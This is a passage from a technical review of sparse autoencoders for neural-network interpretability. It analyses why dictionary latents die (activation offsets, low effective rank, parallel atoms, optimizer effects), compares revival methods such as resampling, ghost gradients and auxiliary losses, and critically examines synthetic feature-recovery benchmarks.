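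A silent latent can therefore start firing only if something else changes. The live latents can shift the offset b, which all latents share. In a TopK SAE, the values of the live latents can also fall until a silent one ranks among the k largest.

The optimizer can undo such a revival. Most researchers train SAEs with Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradients by a running estimate of their size. When a latent doesn't fire for a long time, both decay to almost zero. With Adam's usual settings, the next gradient is then multiplied by 0.1 in the average and by √0.001, or about 0.03, in the size estimate. This makes the first update about three times as large as it would be under a steady gradient. Even if the latent doesn't fire again, the average keeps moving its weights, by about 30 times the learning rate in total. A change this large can make the latent go dead again.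 Simon and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who substantially reduced this kind of death with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates its averages only when a gradient isn't zero.

### The count depends on the test window

A latent can look dead because its concept is rare. If it fires on a share f of tokens, independently of one another, the probability that it stays silent on N tokens is

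(1 − f)ᴺ ≈ e^(−fN)

A latent that fires on one token in a million has a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens, but only a 0.005% chance of not firing in 10 million. Real concepts cluster in particular documents, so distinguishing a rare latent from a dead one takes even more text than these figures suggest.

Simon and colleagues count a latent as dead if it never fires on 100,000 held-out inputs. They found that the number of dead latents levelled off at about that many inputs. Most of their dictionaries had 8,192 latents. A dictionary with millions of latents has room for much rarer concepts, so the same test could count many live latents as dead. Gao and colleagues typically counted a latent as dead only after it had not fired for 10 million tokens. The drawback of such a long window during training is that a latent that has just died still counts as live until the window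 has passed.

### Latents with nothing to learn

An ideal solution can include dead latents. Tang and colleagues construct a solution from the true features by giving each feature one latent and setting the weights of all other latents to zero. Their benchmark has 1,000 features and their SAEs have 16,000 latents, so this solution would leave 94% of the latents dead while representing every feature. Similarly, Dorrell's optimized dictionary for cross-shaped data used only four of its 30 latents.

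An L1 penalty can make it optimal for a latent to stay at zero even when a feature has no latent representing it. In the earlier calculation for a single atom, the best value for a feature of strength a was a − λ/2. If a is below λ/2, the best value is zero, so representing a feature that never exceeds this strength doesn't reduce the loss. Simon and colleagues raised the L1 penalty on an SAE for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. All of its latents could fire at the start, but under the strongest penalty about 80% died during training. Some may have died because training overshot, which a high learning rate can also cause.

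Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a high death rate doesn't by itself show that the dictionary is too wide. A better test is to revive the dead latents and compare the new dictionary with the original at equal L0. If reconstruction doesn't improve and no new concepts appear, the revived latents were probably surplus.

### Activations with a large offset

The SAEs for GPT-2 and AlphaFold3 had the same width, so the difference between the two models has another explanation. In some networks, a few coordinates of the activation are large and nearly constant on every input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If an encoder row has a weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate, that coordinate adds about 10 to the latent's pre-activation on every input, so the latent always fires. With a weight of −0.01,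 it subtracts about 10, and the latent never fires. Whether a latent fires depends on the input only if this weight is close to zero.

#### The formula for ReLU

Simon and colleagues turn this into a prediction for an untrained SAE, in which the offsets are zero and the encoder rows are random vectors of length one. Let μ be the average activation and σ the list of the coordinates' standard deviations. For a row w, the latent's value before the activation rule is

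w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is a shift that is the same for every input, and the second is a signal that varies with the input. The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector of length L in d dimensions is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of L/√d. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across latents, and the signals have one of about ‖σ‖/√d.

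A latent with a negative shift fires only if its signal exceeds the shift on at least one test input. In N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where C is the level that one normal draw in N exceeds:

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. A latent is dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives the share of dead latents:

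Φ(−C/γ), where γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

The number of dimensions cancels, so the prediction depends only on the size of the average activation relative to the variation around it. It doesn't matter whether the offset comes from one coordinate or many.

The number of test inputs affects the predicted share of dead neurons through C. With γ = 5, the formula gives 27% dead on 1,000 test inputs, 20% on 100,000 and 17% on a million.

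#### The formula for TopK

A latent in a TopK SAE has to rank among the k largest of m on at least one input. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much more than the signals that almost the same k latents rank highest on every input. The value a latent has to reach is then nearly constant, at t‖μ‖/√d, where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m). Replacing zero by this value in the previous argument gives

Φ(t − C/γ)

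This share includes the latents that ReLU already silences. The approximation is accurate for γ above about 3. The table uses 100,000 test inputs, k = 64 and 8,192 latents.

| γ | Dead under ReLU | Dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | approximation not accurate |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| no limit | 50% | 99.2% |

Under ReLU, even a very large offset kills only half of the latents, because half of the random rows point towards it. Under TopK, the same offset can leave as few as k alive. Making the dictionary wider helps little. At γ = 5, increasing the width from 8,192 to 131,072 latents raises the predicted number of live latents only from about 480 to 950.

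#### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first varied γ in synthetic data, and the death rate rose with each increase in γ. They then compared γ with the death rate of untrained SAEs on 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. For AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, the formula predicts that 98% of neurons will be dead, and about 98% were.

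These values of γ come from activations scaled to equal length. Multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change which latents rank highest, but large differences in length increase σ and hide the offset. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, layers with a higher γ had *fewer* dead latents until Simon and colleagues corrected for these differences.

The formula can also predict too many dead latents, because real signals sometimes have more extreme values than a normal distribution. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution, which was enough to activate some latents that the formula predicts are dead.

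For every language model in the study, some training configuration left no dead latents. In Simon and colleagues' example, GPT-2 has a γ below 1. The language-model SAEs were trained on one middle layer per model and had 8,192 latents, so the offset could still have an effect in wider SAEs. But the result makes a large offset an unlikely general explanation for dead latents in language models.

#### Two speeds of recovery

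The SAE subtracts an offset b from every input, so training could in principle learn μ and remove the problem. Simon and colleagues tracked training on synthetic data with γ = 20. Latents that had positive values but ranked below the k largest revived within about 200,000 steps, even when b was held at its starting value. At first, the live latents use large values to reconstruct the offset in the inputs. Once they have learned to reconstruct it, their values fall and other latents can rank among the k largest.

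Latents with only negative values stayed dead permanently when b was fixed and recovered slowly when b could change. For γ up to 5, b reached about 99% of μ in 200,000 steps. After two million steps, it reached about 90% at γ = 20 but only 50–70% at γ of 30 or more, where 75–90% of the latents were still dead.

b learns so slowly for two reasons. First, b has to move the whole distance to μ, while an encoder weight multiplies the input, so a tiny change to the weight has a large effect when μ is large. Second, this lets the live latents learn to reconstruct μ first, leaving little error for b to correct. When Simon and colleagues trained only b, it reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps. In normal training it reached only 87% after a million.

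γ alone determines the share of latents that start dead, but the absolute size of the offset μ affects how many recover. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead. But μ has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

Recovery also causes new deaths. When the values of the live latents fall, some drop below zero, and then only b can revive them. At γ = 20, these deaths offset about half of the revivals, and at γ = 30 they offset nearly all of them. The number of dead latents can therefore look constant while many individual latents die or revive.

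#### Starting at the centre

Setting b to the centre of the activations before training removes the shift, so every latent can fire on some inputs. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, but almost none were dead when b started at the centre.

The revived latents were useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts had at least one latent with an F1 score above 0.7.

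| Latents | Concepts, ordinary start | Concepts, centred start |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred dictionary found more concepts than the largest ordinary one, so these dead latents weren't surplus. On synthetic data with γ = 40, centring raised the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest atom from 0.38 to 0.97.

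The choice of centre can matter because a few tokens with extreme activations can pull the mean far from most of the data. In one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of latents were dead before training when the activations were not centred, 89% when b was the mean, and none when b was the geometric median. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median, which they estimate from 500 tokens.

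### Activations that vary in few directions

Centring failed on one model, Evo1, which Arc Institute researchers trained on genomes. It lowered the initial death rate from 96% to 73%, but about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance in Evo1's activations.

An extreme case shows why this is harmful. Suppose all the variation lies along one direction u. A centred activation is then su for some number s, and a latent with row w has the value s(w·u). The same k latents rank highest for every positive s, and another k rank highest for every negative s, so at most 2k latents can fire, however wide the dictionary is. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, at least 98.4% are dead.

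Simon and colleagues measure this with the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the components' shares of the variance. If r components share the variance equally, the effective rank is r. After centring, more than 20% of latents stayed dead only in layers where the effective rank was below about 2% of the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, it was at least 31% of the number of dimensions in every layer listed in the comparison, so a low effective rank seems unlikely to cause dead latents for their residual activations.

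Whitening, which rescales the principal components to equal variance, removed all initial deaths on every model tested. On Evo1, whitening about 60% of the way was enough. Rescaling the original coordinates instead only lowered the death rate from 73% to 49%, because the coordinates remained correlated. But whitening also makes the reconstruction error weight all directions equally, even those with very little variance, so the SAE may use latents on directions that matter little to the network.

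Wang and colleagues had found a milder form of the same problem in the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Their method, Active Subspace Initialization, leaves the data unchanged and initializes the encoder rows and atoms within the span of the directions of greatest variance. It uses 768 directions by default, which suits their attention outputs, whose effective ranks are between 1,000 and 2,400. But on Evo1, Simon and colleagues got low death rates only with one or two directions, which meant all the latents started on a line or in a plane. The method could still benefit a language-model SAE trained on attention outputs.

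### Nearly parallel atoms

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead neurons to the geometry of the dictionary. They treat the encoder's output as an approximation of the best code under an L1 penalty, and argue that this code is unstable when atoms are nearly parallel.

When two active atoms are one degree apart, moving the activation by 0.01 at a right angle to them raises one latent's best value by 0.57 and lowers the other's by the same amount. An encoder needs very large weights to follow such changes. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, training doesn't produce weights that large, but instead pushes the values of the unstable latents below zero, so those latents die.

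Only part of this argument is a theorem. Chaudhry and colleagues don't prove that training silences the latents when the encoder can't follow the best code. The encoder could instead compute an inaccurate code, for example by giving both latents similar values. The paper also doesn't report whether the latents that die are the ones with nearly parallel atoms.

#### The elastic-net SAE

Their remedy comes from elastic-net regression, which adds a squared penalty to L1. The loss is the average of

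½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ uᵢzᵢ + λ₂‖z‖²

where uᵢ is an adjustable weight for latent i. For fixed weights, Chaudhry and colleagues prove that moving an activation by some distance moves its best code by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times that distance. For the λ₂ of 0.0001 that they use on language models, this is a factor of 35. In the example with two atoms, the changes of 0.57 shrink to about 0.25.

The squared penalty can also keep similar latents alive more directly. If two latents have identical atoms and their values must add up to 2, the L1 penalty is 2 however they split the total. The squared penalty is 4 if one latent has the value 2 and the other 0, but only 2 if both have the value 1. Because the penalty is lower when they split the total, both latents fire and stay alive, though they represent only one feature.

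The weights uᵢ are meant to reduce shrinkage. Each is inversely proportional to the square root of its latent's average activity, capped at 10. A latent with 1% of the activity of a very active reference group has a weight of 10, while the group has a weight of 1. Chaudhry and colleagues say in one passage that very active latents get the stronger penalty, but their formula penalizes less active latents more. This should make latents that represent rare concepts more likely to die, so Chaudhry and colleagues delay the weights until the latents have had time to learn.

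#### Results and an alternative explanation

The table compares this SAE with TopK. The synthetic data had 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, with 16 atoms active on each input. A coherence setting of 0.9 means any two atoms have a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

| Data | Target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
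| Synthetic, coherence 0.9 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

Chaudhry and colleagues trained all of these SAEs without resampling or an auxiliary loss to isolate the effect of the new loss. As a result, the TopK results are worse than those of a normal TopK SAE, and the experiment doesn't show whether the elastic net beats the usual ways of reviving dead neurons.

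On Llama, the elastic-net SAE reconstructs poorly. With an L0 of about 128, it explains less variance than TopK does with an L0 of 32, although it has about five times as many live latents. Some of its live latents may be near-duplicates. On Pythia at an L0 of 32, the 90th percentile of the overlap between atoms was 0.63, compared with 0.33 for TopK. But on Llama the overlap was lower than for TopK, so duplication can't fully explain the poor reconstruction there.

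A large offset in the activations could also explain the synthetic result. The atoms overlap because they all contain the same direction, and their strengths are always positive, between 1 and 3, so sixteen active atoms add up to an offset of length about 30. Activations typically lie about 3.4 away from this offset, so γ is about 9. At a coherence setting of zero, γ would be only about 0.1. For γ = 9 and 100,000 test inputs, the formulas for offset activations predict that 95% of latents are dead under TopK and 32% under ReLU, which the elastic-net SAE uses. After training, the measured rates were 98% and 41%. The formulas describe untrained SAEs, so some of this agreement may be a coincidence. Because b started at zero in these experiments, separating the effect of the offset from that of parallel atoms would require a run with b started at the centre.

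### Reviving latents during training

The usual revival methods give dead latents new weights or an artificial gradient. They can be used without knowing why the latents died, but they work better for some causes than for others.

#### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues replaced the weights of dead latents four times during training:

1. They listed the latents that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
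2. They computed the SAE's loss on a large sample of inputs.
3. For each dead latent, they drew one input from this sample, with a probability proportional to its squared loss.
4. They made the latent's atom and encoder row point towards this input. The atom had length one, and the row was a fifth as long as the average row of a live latent.
5. They set the latent's own offset to zero and reset Adam's averages.

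The new latent initially points toward an input that the SAE reconstructs badly, and its row's small norm keeps it from immediately disturbing the live latents. About 4% of the 4,096 latents in the main dictionary were dead after training.

Resampling is a natural remedy for partial minima like the earlier example, where one latent represents two features and the other is inactive. Restarting the inactive latent could separate the two features.

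To test this, Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 4,096 tokens per step for 30,000 steps. The run that resampled dead latents after 5,000 steps ended with a lower loss than the run without resampling. They interpret the lower loss as an escape from partial minima. But they don't report the number of dead latents or any measure of recovery, and more live latents would normally lower the loss even if no latent had mixed two features.

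Resampling is less effective when the activations have a large offset that b hasn't learned. A typical input then has a cosine similarity of γ/√(1 + γ²) with the offset μ, which is 0.98 at γ = 5. Every restarted latent therefore points almost along μ and fires on nearly every input, so it is no longer dead but doesn't detect anything specific. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by starting b at the centre of the activations.

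Frequent resampling doesn't guarantee a low death rate either. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) resampled every 12,500 steps while training Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, 63% of the latents were still dead at one site in Pythia-1B, and 84% at one site in another language model, SmolLM3-3B.

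Wieciech and colleagues then let latents take negative values and halved the SAE's width. At these two sites the death rate fell below 0.01%, and reconstruction was about as good or better, but at three of the six sites they studied, the share of dead latents typically fell only by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2. A signed latent is inactive only when its value is close to zero, so a large negative value no longer turns it off. But the new SAE also had fewer latents and regularly reset the thresholds of dead ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much allowing negative values contributed.

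#### Ghost gradients

Jermyn and Templeton (2024) proposed ghost gradients, which give dead latents a gradient on every step instead of restarting them occasionally. The method computes the SAE's residual, then runs the dead latents alone with an exponential function in place of ReLU. The exponential is never zero, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation contributes to the output and gets a gradient. The method scales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the residual and measures the mismatch between the two. It scales this mismatch to the size of the normal reconstruction error and adds it to the training loss.

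Because of the exponential, the gradient depends strongly on how negative a latent is. A latent with a value of −1 contributes about 8,000 times as much as one with a value of −10. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why ghost gradients did little for latents that an offset had pushed far below zero. Ghost gradients did partly help latents that a strong L1 penalty had killed during training.

#### The auxiliary loss

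Gao and colleagues use a similar idea for TopK. Their method counts a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for a set number of tokens. On each input, it uses the dead latents with the largest values, often several hundred, to reconstruct the SAE's residual. It adds the squared error of this second reconstruction to the loss with a small weight, usually 1/32. This trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss, and they fire again once their values are large enough for TopK to select them.

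The auxiliary loss gives a gradient to latents that have positive values but rank too low to be selected. In the version that Simon and colleagues tested, latents with negative values still get no gradient, because ReLU is applied before the second reconstruction. The loss mainly kept latents from dropping below zero while the others recovered, and it didn't make b learn faster. This was enough at moderate γ but not at γ of 30 or above, where most dead latents had started below zero. On ESM3, the auxiliary loss lowered the final death rate from about 75% to about 25%.

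#### Death rates in large dictionaries

Gao and colleagues reported that up to 90% of latents can die in large SAEs without countermeasures. When they used the auxiliary loss and initialized each encoder row parallel to its atom, only 7% of latents died in their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2%, 35% and 65% of their latents, respectively, were dead. The largest SAE had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Some of the dead latents may have represented concepts too rare to appear in the sample.

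The SAEs also differed in activation rule, training data and the model they were trained on, so we can't credit the auxiliary loss with the whole difference between 65% and 7%. Simon and colleagues also point out that Gao and colleagues centred the activations, as Bricken and colleagues had done, while later SAEs from Anthropic were trained without this step.

### Finding the cause

Counting dead latents before training is the quickest way to narrow down the cause. If many are already dead, the activations are the cause, and γ and the effective rank show whether the problem is an offset or too few directions. Both can be computed from a batch of activations. If the latents die during training, the sparsity penalty, the learning rate or the optimizer is a more likely cause.

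| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy | What doesn't reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test window too short | The count falls when the sample grows | Test on more tokens | Any change to training |
| More latents than useful features | Revived latents improve neither reconstruction nor coverage of concepts | A narrower dictionary | Resampling, which restarts latents that have nothing to learn |
| Large offset | γ is well above 1 | Start b at the geometric median | The auxiliary loss, for latents below zero |
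| Few directions of variation | The effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions | Whitening, or a start within the main directions in milder cases | Centring |
| Nearly parallel atoms | Deaths remain after centring, mainly among similar atoms | An elastic net, at the cost of reconstruction | Centring |
| Too much sparsity pressure or too high a learning rate | Latents die during training, and fewer do at lower settings | Lower the setting | Centring |
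| Partial minimum | Revived latents take over features that others had mixed | Resampling or the auxiliary loss | Longer training alone |

Chen and colleagues' bias adaptation raises the offset of any latent that almost never fires. This could also revive latents whose pre-activations are below zero, because it can compensate for a large μ separately in each latent. But it would force surplus latents to fire too, so a low death rate under this method is little evidence that the dictionary has the right width.

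## Testing recovery on synthetic data with known features

With synthetic data, researchers can compare each true feature with what an SAE has learned. They can also violate one assumption at a time, for example by making some features much rarer than others, and measure how much recovery worsens. Three recent synthetic benchmarks use between 1,000 and 16,384 features. Each has its own data and definition of a match, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns against treating their percentages as a common recovery rate.

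### The Linear Representation Bench

Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench to follow the data model used in their theorems. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions start random, and gradient descent pushes them apart until no two have a cosine similarity above 0.1. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, so an input has about ten active features. With 100,000 inputs, each feature is active about 1,000 times.

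The SAEs have 16,000 latents. For each true feature, Tang and colleagues find the encoder row with the highest absolute cosine similarity to it and count the feature as recovered if that similarity is above 0.95. The table also shows their anchoring method, which the next part explains.

| Method | Recovery | Average best match | Recovery with anchoring | Average best match with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
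| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0.205 | 0% | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0.237 | 0% | 0.333 |
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 0.983 | 87.6% | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.8% | 0.981 | 89.4% | 0.988 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 83.7% | 0.982 | 87.3% | 0.985 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 0.838 | 25.1% | 0.838 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 0.940 | 57.7% | 0.941 |

TopK comes close to recovering the 15% of features it misses. Even if all the others matched perfectly, the best matches for the missed features would have to average at least 0.89 for the overall average to be 0.983. The ReLU result of 0.205 is a much clearer failure. It is only slightly better than chance, since a feature's best match among 16,000 random directions would be about 0.15.

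Part of the ReLU failure could come from scoring encoder rows instead of atoms. A row that reads a feature well also has to cancel the other features, so it may not point in the feature's direction. For 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best linear readout of a feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.48 with that feature. The benchmark's directions overlap less than random ones, which should make this effect smaller, but the decoder may still have found some of the features despite the score of 0%.

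Tang and colleagues attribute the ReLU and JumpReLU failures to too little pressure towards sparse codes. This is plausible, because 1,536 latents are enough for a ReLU SAE to reconstruct everything without recovering any features, and these SAEs have ten times as many. The TopK results also suggest that sparsity matters, since lowering k from 128 to 32 raised recovery from 86.7% to 100%. A lower k also helped in the earlier experiment with 128 features.

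### Feature anchoring

Feature anchoring fixes part of the dictionary in advance, using directions that are already known. It adds this penalty to the loss:

λ Σ (‖eᵢ − uᵢ‖² + ‖dᵢ − vᵢ‖²)

The sum is over the anchored latents. Latent i has encoder row eᵢ and atom dᵢ. Its known feature has direction uᵢ in the encoder's input and vᵢ in the target, which are the same for an SAE. Anchoring can help with the remaining features only indirectly, by leaving fewer ways to divide them among the other latents.

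The scores in the table exclude the anchored features, so the gains come from features that the SAE learned without anchoring. The gains are 2.7 to 4.6 percentage points for the three SAEs that limit the number of active latents, and at most 1.5 for transcoders and crosscoders. Lowering k helped TopK more than anchoring did. At k = 64, anchoring reduced recovery from 93.9% to 93.4%.

The largest credible gain was for JumpReLU. On data where each feature was active on 0.5% of inputs, 100 anchors raised recovery from 11.8% to 74.8%. Even if this figure includes all the anchors, the SAE recovered 72% of the other 900 features. This was the sparsest data tested, though Tang and colleagues present it as the densest. They label the number they varied as the probability that a feature is inactive, but the results for 0.01 repeat those of the main experiment, where features are active on 1% of inputs.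 The experiment therefore doesn't support their conclusion that anchoring helps most when features often occur together.

#### An ablation with impossible numbers

Another experiment varied the number of true features, using ReLU SAEs and 100 anchors.

| True features | Recovery | Average best match | Recovery with anchoring | Average best match with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0% | 0.361 | 100% | 0.436 |
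| 900 | 0% | 0.298 | 98.9% | 0.345 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.254 | 85.5% | 0.292 |
| 1,400 | 0% | 0.181 | 8.6% | 0.207 |

A recovery of 100% with an average best match of 0.436 is impossible at a threshold of 0.95 or 0.9, the two values Tang and colleagues call typical, because if every feature's best match is above the threshold, the average must be too. They give no threshold for this experiment, and no single threshold fits the table. With 800 features and no anchors, at least one feature has a best match of 0.361 or more, but none counts as recovered, so the threshold must be at least 0.361. With 900 features and anchors, 98.9% of features are above the threshold and the average is 0.345, so the threshold must be below 0.349.

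The row for 1,000 features also contradicts another ablation, in which a ReLU SAE with the same number of features, dimensions and anchors recovered 0%. The percentages are shares of all features, including the anchors. With 1,400 features, 8.6% is 120 features, and 100 of those could be anchors. The anchors could also account for the whole increase in the average best match. This experiment therefore provides no usable evidence that anchoring helps an SAE find other features.

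#### Anchors from image classes

Tang and colleagues also tested anchoring on image vectors from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The true features are unknown, so they substituted the average vector of each class and used 30 of these averages as anchors. Anchoring raised TopK's recovery from 0% to 24% and its average best match from 0.52 to 0.85.

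Class averages are both the anchors and the standard for success, so an SAE scores well by representing them, whether or not CLIP uses them as features. The averages also share a component, because Tang and colleagues don't subtract the mean of all images. If this component makes up 80% of each average's squared length, two otherwise unrelated classes have a cosine similarity of 0.8. A latent anchored to one class would then match all the others almost as closely as the reported 0.85. A better test would remove the shared component and use labels unrelated to the anchors, such as colour or texture.

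### When some features are rare

Every feature in the Linear Representation Bench is equally common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared equal and unequal feature frequencies on data with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The features were independent, and an average of 20 were active on each input. The SAEs' number of latents and target L0 both matched the data, which are advantages nobody has with a language model.

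When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the second version, feature frequencies ranged from 6.3% of inputs to about three in a million. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, while the other three recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

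Only the frequencies changed between the two versions, so they caused TopK's decline. Most of the features it recovered were common ones. In this distribution, the most common 9% of features account for 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct fairly well while missing most of the dictionary, and finding another rare feature barely lowers its loss.

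The contrast between TopK and BatchTopK is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, but the two differed by only 0.1 percentage points on the Linear Representation Bench. The new data are much harder because 20 active features in 100 dimensions cause random errors of about 0.45 in the value of a latent whose feature has strength 1. With ten active features in 768 dimensions, the errors would be about 0.11. The choice between TopK and BatchTopK may matter only when interference is as strong as it is in the new data.

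### SynthSAEBench

Features in both of these data sets are independent, which rules out hierarchies and therefore absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, add hierarchy and correlation to a much larger set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They generate each activation in several steps:

1. They draw one normally distributed number per feature, with weak correlations between the numbers. A feature is provisionally active if its number passes a threshold set by its frequency. The frequencies follow a power law, from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%.
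2. They apply the hierarchy. It consists of 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and there are three levels below the root. A child can be active only with its parent, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time. The trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 belong to no hierarchy.
3. They give each active feature a random strength. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
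4. They add up the directions, multiplied by these strengths, and a constant offset.

On average, 34 features are active on each input. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume the same is true of SAEs for language models.

These tests measure recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each atom with a different true feature to maximize total similarity, then averages the pairs' absolute cosine similarities. The F1 score measures how well each latent's firing predicts whether its best-matching feature is active.

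#### Results by architecture

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at values of L0 from 15 to 45, with five runs for each setting.

| SAE | Reconstruction | Recovery | Dead latents at an L0 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | poor | best, with F1 up to about 0.88 | most |
| BatchTopK | intermediate | intermediate | some |
| JumpReLU | intermediate | intermediate | few |
| Matching pursuit | best | poor | none |
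| ReLU with L1 | poor | poor | none, if the penalty increases gradually |

JumpReLU and BatchTopK did about equally well. This suggests that JumpReLU scored 0% on the Linear Representation Bench because of how it was set up for that benchmark, not because of its activation rule, especially since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the sparsity penalty during training to reach the intended L0.

The nested sizes of the Matryoshka SAE may have helped it, because the three smallest (128, 512 and 2,048) match the numbers of features in the top three levels of the hierarchy. But it also did best on a variant with six levels below the root and two children per parent, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on this match.

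Linear probes trained on labelled examples detected features better than even the best SAE. Probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear readout can find the information that the SAEs miss. Raising L0 made the latents miss fewer cases but fire more often when their feature was absent, the same trade-off as in the first-letter experiments.

#### Better reconstruction with worse recovery

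The matching pursuit results show most clearly that reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features the same, which makes the features overlap more. As the overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, but matching pursuit explained more, even though its MCC and F1 both fell.

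A search through many overlapping atoms can partly reconstruct almost any vector, even if none of the atoms is correct. Suppose the atoms are random and matching pursuit picks 25 of 4,096. They would account for about an eighth of a random vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, and about half in 256 dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues got better dictionaries from more expressive encoders, but that improvement therefore doesn't always carry over to larger sets of features.

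Other changes to the data had smaller or mixed effects. Stronger correlations slightly reduced F1 while improving reconstruction for most SAEs, which is what hedging would produce. When feature strengths varied more, MCC rose but F1 fell. If a feature is sometimes very strong, its direction is easier to learn, but its weak activations are hard to distinguish from interference. The L1 SAE had the highest MCC in this setting.

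#### Dead latents at low L0

At an L0 of 15, many latents died in the Matryoshka SAE, which lowered its recovery scores, and some died in the BatchTopK SAE, even though both had an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Rare features can't explain these deaths, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested on a million inputs, and even the rarest feature should be active on about 500 of them. Most of the latents still fired occasionally, so they suspect that training had settled in a poor local minimum.

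Part of the problem was that the auxiliary loss uses the residual of the full SAE, which is much smaller than the residual left by the first 128 latents alone. Training each dead latent on the error of its own nested dictionary reduced the number of deaths but didn't eliminate them.

### Checking the scores themselves

Random dictionaries provide a baseline for these scores. For each data set, the table lists estimates of this baseline and of the typical error that interference causes in a latent's value.

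| Data | True features | Dimensions | Active features | Interference | Best match with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, and nearly all had an MCC between 0.56 and 0.79. These scores are far above chance, but MCC is an average, so it doesn't show how many features an SAE recovered. An MCC of 0.79 could mean that every atom matches its feature with a similarity of 0.79, or that three quarters of the atoms match perfectly and the rest match no better than random.

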